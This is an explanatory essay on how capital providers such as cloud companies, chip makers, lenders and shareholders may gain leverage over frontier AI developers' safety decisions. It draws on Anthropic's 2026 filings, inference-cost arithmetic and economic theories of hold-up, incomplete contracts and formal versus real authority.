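# Inference compute and the power of capital providers over AI developers

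## Who pays for AI compute, and what it means to control a developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Google DeepMind gets its compute from its parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and several of the companies that rent it to them or make the chips have also lent them money or bought their shares. How much influence this gives the suppliers matters most for decisions about safety, such as whether to stop training a model that looks dangerous or to keep it off the market.

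The terms are clearest at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because the company listed on the stock market in November 2026 and had to publish many of its contracts. It blacked out much of their content, including chip prices and the revenue targets behind some of its funding (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). When the share offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC Partners had bought about another $26.0 billion of its stock in a private sale. Five of these seven companies already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to lend it the money for the rent, and now owns about $1 billion of its shares.

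Amazon and Google own even larger shares of Anthropic, 14.6 and 13.4 per cent. Both also rent chips to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee, and offer models that compete with it. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that such partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

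Yet none of these suppliers' shares carries a vote on general matters. The suppliers still seem to have some power over Anthropic through their contracts, which set when it can draw on promised funding, which deliveries unlock payments, and what happens if it misses the rent. Zinner cautions that a supplier can hold such rights without ever having used them to press Anthropic, so the contracts may overstate the suppliers' power.

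Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the company means that, people other than its shareholders have a large stake in who can make it wait and who can make it too expensive to do so.

### The parties

A capital provider is any party that funds a developer's compute, whether a cloud company, a chip maker, a lender or a shareholder. One company can be several of these at once.

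AI developers buy the compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates their compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same computing power. Its median estimates for December 2025 are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and OpenAI could easily have no real lead over Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI is unusual because its owner, the rocket company SpaceX, has its own data centres and now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor of SpaceXAI.

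Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that own huge stocks of chips. The parent is the lab's owner, supplier and financier, and it doesn't need loan conditions or purchase contracts to get its way because it can give the chips to someone else. Google divides its compute among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. At least on paper, then, the parent's management controls an in-house lab. An independent developer has to bargain for its chips, but it can also look for another supplier, and it answers to its own board.

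Cloud companies own data centres and rent out the computing power in them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so a cloud company that lost one of them as a customer would have other customers and other uses for its chips.

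Chip makers are one step earlier in the supply chain. Nvidia and AMD design the processors most people associate with AI, Broadcom supplies Google's in-house chips (TPUs), TSMC manufactures chips for other firms, and Micron makes memory. Google and Amazon fall into both groups, because they design chips and also rent them out as cloud companies. A chip maker that invests in an AI developer is funding a company that buys its products directly or gets them through one of its customers.

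Banks lend money, and so do private credit funds, which gather it from institutions such as insurers and lend it without a bank in between. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan package, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, for Google chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. The lenders are repaid from Anthropic's lease payments, with the chips as security. They gain nothing more if Anthropic does well, so they want it to pay its rent on time for five years.

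Investors who buy shares in a developer want it to grow. Anthropic (2025) named the hedge fund Coatue, funds affiliated with the asset manager BlackRock, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar among the significant investors in a single funding round. Since the listing, the public can buy shares too. A pension fund gains only if the shares do well, but a cloud company with the same shares also earns money each time the developer rents another chip, so it might welcome spending that a pension fund would think reckless.

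### What the compute is for

A model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts step by step until the model's output improves. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

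Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Each question to a chatbot requires inference, as does each step an AI agent takes on a programming task. The largest training runs have a budget and an end date, but inference for customers continues as long as anyone uses the model, and the compute it needs grows with the number of users and the amount of work the model does for each.

Training and inference overlap in practice. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference, because the model has to generate attempts to be graded. Developers also run models for their own staff. Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the finished model, is only a small part of research spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. At OpenAI, experiments account for much of the rest. OpenAI split its total compute about evenly between research and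 inference in 2025, whereas research had the larger share in 2024.

Training and inference compute affect the balance of power between capital providers and developers differently, mostly because of timing. A developer can postpone a training run and lose some months, but if it runs short of compute for inference, paying customers notice the same day.

### Formal control, effective control and leverage

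"Control" can mean several things. Formal control is the legal right to decide, through votes, board appointments or contract terms. For example, someone who owns 60 per cent of a bakery can replace its manager even if she has never been in the kitchen. At Anthropic, the co-founders and a trust whose members have no financial stake hold formal control, and no supplier has any.

Effective control is the power to determine what happens in practice, with or without the legal right. Suppose the bakery's owner moves abroad and signs whatever the manager sends her. The manager then sets the prices, hires the staff and chooses what to bake. She could still dismiss him, but he has effective control until she does.

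Leverage here means the ability to influence another party's decision by changing the consequences of refusal, not the use of debt. Suppose a supermarket buys most of a bakery's bread and asks it to stop supplying a rival shop. The bakery can refuse, but it probably won't if that means losing the supermarket's orders and half its staff. If another supermarket nearby would buy the bread at the same price, the first has very little leverage, however large it is.

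A funder's or supplier's leverage over a developer depends on the developer's alternatives, and Anthropic has some. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion on hand, which makes it easy to decline any one loan. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it also plans its own data centres. Money helps less against a supplier whose power comes from scarce chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) includes an estimate that demand for tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a developer with plenty of money can still find no data centre to rent.

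Leverage over one decision need not extend to others. A lender may be able to insist on payment dates but have neither the means nor the wish to interfere with how a developer tests its models. Leverage can also work without anyone making a demand. Managers who expect a large investor to object may drop a plan before the investor hears of it. No contract or prospectus would record that, so leverage is hard to prove or rule out.

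Financial pressure is weaker than control but easily mistaken for it. A developer with heavy bills may feel unable to pause even though no creditor is making that decision or cares about the outcome. The effect on the model's safety may be the same as under an investor's control, but the difference matters to a regulator, because limiting an investor's rights would not reduce the developer's bills.

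### The decisions at stake

A safety-relevant decision is a choice about pausing, testing, releasing, restricting or withdrawing a model, or about resources for safety work. Five kinds are most common, and a capital provider's interest differs among them.

Pausing training is the most drastic step. It leaves rented chips idle unless the developer can use them for something else, and it lets competitors catch up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that it would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. Delaying or withholding a release costs revenue more directly, because the developer has already paid for the training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* describes how Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release and used it with partners to find and close security holes.

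Chips that researchers use to study a model's flaws cannot serve customers at the same time, and an outsider would rarely notice a cut in compute for safety work. Use restrictions, which determine who may use a model and for what, can lose a developer some sales. Pressure for them can come from outside the company, including from its investors. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its newest models, after Amazon's chief executive had been among those raising security concerns, according to a Reuters source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). A capital provider's influence therefore does not always push towards less caution. Outside testing, which gives independent evaluators access to a model, uses little compute but may delay a launch or reveal something embarrassing.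 Anthropic appears willing to accept evaluators inside the company whether or not its rivals do.

### Four routes of influence

The best official account of how suppliers might affect such decisions comes from the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection regulator. In January 2024 it ordered the companies involved in three partnerships to provide non-public information about them: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. A year later its staff reported that the deals combined equity and revenue-sharing rights, billions of dollars in spending commitments, and "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" over the developers. The study was narrow, and the staff did not attempt a full legal or economic analysis, but they had seen documents that the public had not. The rights they described go well beyond those a cloud provider ordinarily has over a customer.

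Purchase contracts are one way that suppliers can gain power over a developer. The developer reserves compute years ahead and commits to pay for it. Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It owes Microsoft, Google and Amazon minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Using less compute, for safety or any other reason, does not by itself reduce those minimums. Suppliers also have influence over how soon new capacity arrives.

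Loans and other promised funding can influence a developer through their conditions. Google agreed to provide Anthropic with further financing on request, but part of that money depends on revenue targets, and Google may defer it if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has historically beaten the targets. Still, a long delay to an important model could lower revenue, which could hold up the money even if nobody at Google had an opinion about the delay.

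Company law was built around control through shares and board rights. Shareholders with votes can elect directors, and some investors negotiate for a board seat or a veto over particular decisions. Shareholders without votes, such as the suppliers that hold shares in Anthropic, have weaker options. They can ask for a meeting, sell their stake, or decline to join the next funding round.

The last route is sales through cloud platforms. Many businesses buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and those sales made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The cloud company takes a fee and sees Anthropic's prices and commercial terms across its platform. It may also run the machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may lack operational control over the compute behind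 these sales and so be unable to move it to research. Anthropic might therefore be unable to move some of the chips that run Claude from serving customers to safety work.

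## How inference spending changes a developer's costs

A developer runs its models to answer customers, to produce data for training new models, and to do work for its own staff. All three uses are inference, and much of it can run on the same chips, but customers pay directly only for the first.

When a model starts using more tokens for each task, the effect on a developer's finances depends on how its customers pay. Businesses whose software calls a model usually pay by the token, so longer answers raise the developer's revenue as well as its costs. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so heavy users can cost more than they pay, though usage limits cap the loss. Other customers or investors have to cover the cost of free users' queries. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, puts usage-based fees at 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine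 months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21 per cent. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing.

Inference during training includes generating synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, and making the attempts graded in reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Synthetic data and other newer methods can now use a significant amount too. Customers don't buy the tokens used in training, so the developer pays for them with investors' money or profits from older models before the new model earns anything.

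A developer's staff use AI agents for jobs such as writing code or monitoring a training run. The tokens these agents use bring in no revenue, although the agents may save on salaries or get the next model out sooner.

### The compute bill as a formula

A developer's total compute cost over some period is roughly

*C* = *T* + *c* × (*S* + *G* + *W*)

where *T* is the cost of one-off training runs and the experiments that precede them, and *c* is the cost of producing one token. *S*, *G* and *W* are the numbers of tokens that the developer uses for serving customers, generating training data and internal work. To avoid counting anything twice, *T* covers only the computation that adjusts models, and the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning belong in *G*. A single value for *c* is a simplification. Tokens cost more from a larger model or from chips rented at short notice,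 and less if the job can wait until the machines are quiet.

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on training and then answers one trillion queries at $0.002 each. Serving costs $2 billion, for a total of $7 billion. The developer then adopts inference scaling, which means improving results by using more compute each time a model works on a task. It lets the model reason at length before replying, so each query takes ten times as many tokens. Serving now costs $20 billion, and the total rises to $25 billion.

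The developer could instead keep the answers short and spend the extra $18 billion on generating training data. The bill would again be $25 billion, but the developer would have to find most of the money before it had anything to sell.

| Illustrative costs | Short answers | Ten times the tokens per answer | Short answers, extra tokens in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | $5bn | $5bn | $5bn |
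| Generating training data | – | – | $18bn |
| Serving customers | $2bn | $20bn | $2bn |
| Total | $7bn | $25bn | $25bn |
| Cost of one more query | $0.002 | $0.02 | $0.002 |
| Spent before the first sale | $5bn | $5bn | $23bn |

The last row assumes that the developer can rent chips for serving as the queries arrive.

If the number of queries doubles, the average cost of a query falls by 36 per cent in the first column, by 10 per cent in the second and by 46 per cent in the third. Being large is therefore a much greater advantage when most of the money goes into training than when most of it goes into answering queries. Long answers also need more chips, so the developer in the second column needs ten times as much serving capacity for the same customers.

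### Ord's argument

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) examined what would follow if developers put most of their additional compute into inference. He wrote it after reports that larger pre-training runs had produced disappointing gains, and soon after OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when given more compute to reason with.

Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much inference on a task improves results about as much as using five times as much pre-training compute. The research behind it gives a range of roughly three to ten times. The gains are largest where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. With many techniques, adding compute beyond a certain point does little, although developers were quickly finding ways to raise that limit.

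Ord first considers what happens if the extra inference goes into deployment, meaning the answers that customers receive. Previously, the business resembled software, with high development costs and a low cost for each additional customer. These costs encourage companies to set low prices and attract as many users as possible, which tends to leave few companies in the market. If each answer becomes expensive, this advantage of size shrinks, and Ord suggests that smaller companies might have more room. A new model would also reach fewer people at first, because with a hundred times the inference per task, the same chips can handle only one per cent as many tasks at once.

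Developers could instead use the extra inference during training. Ord illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network could suggest good moves without looking ahead. A search procedure called on the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made it play better but took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's results directly, and repeated the process with the improved network. The finished network was stronger even without search. If developers can do the same with language models, they pay for the extra computation once, during training, and can then sell answers that are cheap to produce, so their costs stay close to those of a software business. Ord also thinks that repeating these steps could lead to explosive growth in capabilities.

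Ord expected developers to scale both kinds of inference. The 2026 figures give some idea of the mixture, at least at Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

The most widely reported figures for Anthropic's revenue and computing costs are inconsistent. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion, while the tokens it served to customers cost $2.4 billion and computing and infrastructure for research cost $9.7 billion. The article also reports Anthropic's statement that it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. But the two costs total $12.1 billion, which would mean only about $1.35 of revenue per dollar.

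The $9.7 billion figure is probably the mistake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for all uses in the same six months, which is less than the $9.7 billion supposedly spent on research alone. The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's whole research and development budget, including salaries and the shares it gives to staff. Dividing the half-year's revenue by $8.945 billion gives $1.82 of revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure expense.

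The "more than two dollars" comes from the second quarter alone. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains that Anthropic calls the measure "compute efficiency" and measures it against its entire spending on compute and infrastructure. The figures below combine his account with Sacra's figures. The compute figures for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the other numbers.

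| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0bn | about $3.0bn | just under $0.70 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7bn | about $3.4bn | about $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 |

Sacra cautions that this ratio is not a gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells. The $2.4 billion serving cost gives a gross margin of about 85 per cent, the same figure as in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Anthropic therefore spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. The $2.4 billion was 135 per cent more than a year earlier, so serving cost about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, or almost 90 cents per dollar on revenue of $1.16 billion.

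Serving also became a smaller part of the compute bill. If serving costs consist entirely of compute, they made up about 44 per cent of the bill in the first half of 2025 and 27 per cent a year later. Spending on other compute grew about fivefold, to at least $6.5 billion.

This is close to the reverse of Ord's deployment scenario. Customers used far more tokens, but most paid by the token, and Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its cost of serving them. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes says businesses are using more agents for more steps, so each task takes more tokens and brings in more money. Like a software company, Anthropic still has high upfront costs and a low cost per additional sale.

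There are two reasons to be careful with the 85 per cent figure. A company can count the compute for its free users as a marketing cost, which would make serving look cheaper than it is. Anthropic also sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that it does not disclose how much it pays each of these companies or how much it earns through each, so an outsider cannot tell whether a direct sale is more profitable than one through a cloud platform. Neither problem is likely to be large enough to explain a fall from 90 cents to 15.

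### The cost of a training run

If at least $6.5 billion of compute went to something other than paying customers in six months, a rough calculation suggests that most of it did not go into training the new models themselves.

A US executive order that Ord discusses set its threshold for regulating a model at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. An Nvidia H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours for a run of that size. At an assumed $3 an hour, the run would cost about $200 million, or a little over 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. A run ten times as large would cost about $2 billion, roughly a third of the $6.5 billion, so only several very large runs could account for most of the money. Similarly, Epoch AI found that the final run was a small part of OpenAI's research spending.

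Training would take a larger share of a developer's costs if training runs grew quickly. Ord cited an Epoch AI estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, but he thought growth had since slowed.

The remaining billions must have gone to experiments, generated data, staff use and perhaps free users, but the published totals do not separate them. Epoch AI notes that regulators' methods for counting training compute often leave out synthetic data and similar work. A developer could then spend heavily on generating a model's training data (*G* in the formula) while the model's official training figure (*T*) stayed modest.

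### OpenAI's costs

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 reached the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises them, reporting revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs, more than OpenAI's revenue, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Microsoft received about 81 per cent of OpenAI's direct costs of sales.

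These numbers cover a full year and include all payments to Microsoft, so they do not compare exactly with Anthropic's ratio. Still, Anthropic was in a similar position in late 2025, when it earned less than 70 cents per dollar of compute, and it recovered within two quarters. A developer's losses in one year are therefore not necessarily permanent. OpenAI may find it harder to recover because it has a very large number of free users. By Epoch AI's estimate, inference rose to about half of its compute in 2025, whereas it shrank as a share of Anthropic's bill. Serving more tokens to free users adds costs without the revenue that comes from customers who pay by use. Ord's deployment scenario may therefore describe a free chatbot better than a service for programmers.

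### Staff who use AI agents

Internal use of inference was almost negligible until recently. The investor Tunguz writes on his blog that the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of inference a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 by mid-August. The typical researcher was running four agents in parallel. By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users have bills of up to $23,000 a day.

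OpenAI calculates these amounts at list prices, which it does not pay. If its costs were 15 per cent of its prices, as Anthropic's seem to be, $2,400 of tokens would cost it $360 to produce. However, the list price is closer to the real cost when capacity is short, because OpenAI could have sold the same tokens to customers. At list prices, a thousand researchers who each used the median amount on 250 working days would use $600 million of tokens a year. The average would be well above the median because the heaviest users consume so much.

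Some of this spending replaces human work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They did worse on inference code, failing 75 per cent of those tasks, so agents may not yet reduce the cost of a token much.

Developers have a strong reason to keep increasing this use. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", in which AI improves the next generation of AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic wrote in its amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

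Customer demand limits how many tokens a developer can sell, but not how many it can use internally. A developer could give its agents as much compute as it can afford, as long as they do useful research. More money from capital providers could then turn fairly directly into faster AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has acknowledged it does not know how to reach full self-improvement of this kind safely. Outsiders would also find it hard to detect a slowdown or speed-up in this work, since the agents have no customers who would notice.

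### Falling token prices

Competition pushes down the price of a token. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 5 per cent of its second-quarter revenue. Sacra describes aggressive price cuts by OpenAI and competition from Chinese models that any company can download and run through a provider of its choice.

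Developers can soften the effect by charging more for models that use more compute. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices as $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Ord had expected users with more money to get better answers in this way.

A fall in price also increases the compute a developer needs to make the same profit. Suppose a token sells for $1 and costs 15 cents to produce, leaving 85 cents. If the price halves and the cost stays the same, the developer keeps 35 cents and must sell about 2.4 times as many tokens, which takes about 2.4 times as many chips for serving. The developer does better if the cost of a token falls along with its price, as it may when developers find more efficient ways to run their models. In the earlier example, a developer whose answers take ten times the tokens would again spend $2 billion on serving if each token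 cost a tenth as much.

In the third quarter, Anthropic had to rent $5.0 billion of compute, about half of its compute bill, under short-term commitments. It told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to this expense and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. From the second quarter to the third, its revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by $4.3 billion, so each additional dollar of compute brought in only about $1.25. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and some of the extra compute may have gone into research that has not yet produced revenue.

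### Whether customers can replace investors

Cash flow is the best evidence that customers can pay for a developer's compute. Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra. Operations include research, so customers' payments covered experiments, generated data and the staff's agents as well as serving. Paying employees partly in shares raises this figure, because shares use no cash. Even so, a developer in this position can sustain its current business without new money from its suppliers.

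Growth is harder to pay for this way because a developer has to order capacity years before it knows how many customers will need it. Serving costs rise and fall with the number of tokens only if the developer can rent more or fewer chips as demand changes. Once it has promised to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, much of the cost of serving becomes as fixed as the cost of a training run. Similarly, an airline that has leased its planes spends little to carry an additional passenger but owes the lease even if the seats are empty.

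Anthropic must make $69.8 billion of such payments in the twelve months after September 2026, Sacra reports. Four quarters like the third would bring in $67.8 billion, which would not cover these payments, let alone salaries. Many customers can also reduce their use or leave at short notice. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive a year without growth, though largely on money from investors and lenders.

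Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace the expensive short-term compute with dedicated infrastructure of its own. In some cases it will buy the chips and other data-centre equipment itself. Tully estimates that this equipment makes up around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. Until now, cloud companies have mostly paid for it and recovered the money through rent. The new arrangement should make each token cheaper, but Anthropic will have to raise the money before the equipment brings in any revenue.

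## Why dependence on a supplier gives it bargaining power

A developer can compare offers before it signs a contract for compute. Leaving becomes expensive once it has adapted its software to a supplier's chips and promised customers a service that runs in that supplier's data centres. The supplier may then be able to hold it up, which means demanding better terms because the developer cannot easily move its investment elsewhere.

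### Hold-up

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard example, in which a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day from an owner who also operates it. The owner pays $1,500 a day to run the press, and its purchase price works out to $4,000 a day, so he only breaks even.

Once the press is in place, the owner cannot recover what he paid for it, and the next-best customer in the area would pay $3,500 a day. The publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner still does better by accepting than by leaving. The publisher gains almost $2,000 a day by breaking its word. Klein and colleagues call this $2,000 an appropriable quasi-rent, the difference between what the present user pays for an asset and what the next-best user would pay.

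The owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper with no other press nearby loses sales as soon as the press stops, so the owner can invent breakdowns or maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. A clear contract doesn't fully protect the newspaper, because the damage is done within days, years before a lawsuit would end. Klein and colleagues cite the manufacturer Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the lawsuits were still going on, and the customers who had settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised.

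Companies that fear hold-up keep standby facilities that would otherwise be wasteful, or they invest less in anything that ties them to one partner. Reputation also restrains suppliers, since a supplier that cheats one customer loses future business from that customer and perhaps from others. This works only if the future business is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating, and it works less well when both sides know the relationship is about to end.

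Klein and colleagues' main historical case is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. In 1919 General Motors promised to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, so that Fisher could safely invest in specialised machinery. The contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed bodies then rose sharply, General Motors came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to build plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors had owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919, but the Fisher brothers seem to have kept complete control. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. The economist Ronald Coase later disputed that Fisher had held General Motors up, so the case is weak evidence that hold-up is common.

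### What contracts leave out

Oliver Williamson, another economist who developed the theory, argued that trouble is likely when an investment is worth less outside a relationship and the contract does not settle how to divide the gains. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, accepted this but thought it did not explain why two companies that quarrel over money would stop when one buys the other, since the former owner would be just as self-interested after becoming an employee.

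Grossman and Hart start from the fact that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants another print run that the contract does not mention. The owner of the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call this right to decide a residual right of control, and they define ownership as holding all the rights over an asset that the owner has not given away.

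In their model, two companies first make investments and later bargain over whatever the contract left open. They always reach a deal that is best for them jointly, but the company that owns the assets gets more of the gains because it can refuse to let the other use them. The other company expects this and invests less from the start. Oliver Hart and John Moore later developed this into a general theory of why it matters who owns which assets.

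A developer that rents compute is in the same position as the publisher. If the contract does not settle who gets the next generation of chips first, the cloud company decides. If the contract gives the developer no right to resell capacity during a pause in training, the cloud company probably also decides whether it can.

### When control passes to investors

The same reasoning applies to money. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) describes how shareholders make a company's decisions while it can pay its debts, and creditors gain decision rights if it defaults. The theory behind this comes from *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992), which models a founder with no money and an investor with plenty. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the founder also cares about things like the satisfaction of seeing the project through.

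Hart illustrates the conflict between founder and investor with a project that is losing money. The founder owns 10 per cent of the returns and would get $100 worth of satisfaction from continuing. If closing the project would save $200, closing is better for the two of them together, but the founder would refuse because his share of the saving is only $20. If closing would save only $80, continuing is better for them together, but an investor in control would close it. Aghion and Bolton concluded that control should depend on events, going to the investor when the money matters more and to the founder when the other benefits matter more. The dividing line should be set so that the investor recovers her money on average.

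Actual contracts look much like this. Hart describes a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 young companies, mostly in information technology. If a company did badly, the investors got full control. If it did very well, they kept their claim on the returns but gave up most of their control. Hart notes that the theory does not by itself predict this pattern, since a very successful company may also outgrow its founder. But founders might work less hard if they expected to be dismissed after succeeding. A later response, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting: a comment*, adds that Aghion and Bolton's main result about control holds only under an extra condition.

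A developer's concern for safety could take the place of the founder's satisfaction. Suppose its managers think it is worth $100 million to keep a risky model off the market, and releasing it would earn $80 million. The managers would withhold the model if they had control, but an investor who cared only about money would release it. However, Aghion and Bolton count only the interests of the two parties to the deal when they argue for giving investors control. If a model could harm the public, a transfer of control that is best for the developer and its investors could still be bad for everyone else.

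If an investor wanted to release the model, a rich developer could pay her not to, leaving both better off, but a developer that has run out of money could not. Investor control is therefore most likely to change a safety decision when the developer is already in financial trouble, which is also when contracts tend to give investors control.

### Formal and real authority

Having the right to decide is of limited use to someone who doesn't understand the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use the terms formal authority and real authority for formal and effective control. In their model, a boss can overrule a subordinate but may know too little about the options to choose between them. If she learns enough with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*, the subordinate's choice goes through with probability

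(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the boss understands one decision in five and the subordinate nine in ten. The subordinate then gets his way 72 per cent of the time, although he has no right to decide anything. The boss accepts his proposals because picking an option blindly could be much worse and because their interests partly overlap.

Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates have more real authority when the boss is overloaded, when the decision is urgent, or when several owners must agree before intervening. All three could help a developer's staff. A pension fund is unlikely to know whether a model's test results are alarming, and a dozen investors would struggle to agree on what to do about them.

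A cloud company is different because it often trains its own models and can judge the results itself. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute. But the suppliers cannot simply overrule Anthropic's managers, because their shares carry no general vote. Their influence would have to come from Anthropic's dependence on them, which Aghion and Tirole's model does not include.

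The model suggests that such influence could make a developer more secretive. A subordinate whose aims are very different from his boss's has a reason to tell her less, because she could use the information to overrule him. A developer that expected its investors to oppose a pause might likewise avoid telling them how worried it was.

### Dividing the gains from a deal

The mathematician John Nash worked out a simple way to predict how two equally skilled bargainers will divide the gains from a deal. Each gets its outside option, which is what it would have if the deal ended, plus half of whatever is left. If the deal is worth *V*, the developer's outside option is *d* and the supplier's is *s*, the developer gets

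*d* + (*V* − *d* − *s*) / 2

Suppose a deal for compute is worth 100, the developer's outside option is worth 10 and the supplier's is worth 30. That leaves 60 to divide. If they split it equally, the developer gets 10 plus 30, or 40, and the supplier gets 60. If a second supplier's offer raises the developer's outside option to 40, only 30 is left to divide, and the developer gets 40 plus 15, or 55. The developer gains 15 even if it never buys from the second supplier.

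| Illustrative case | Developer's outside option | Supplier's outside option | Developer gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| A second supplier makes an offer | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| One supplier, with other buyers waiting | 10 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
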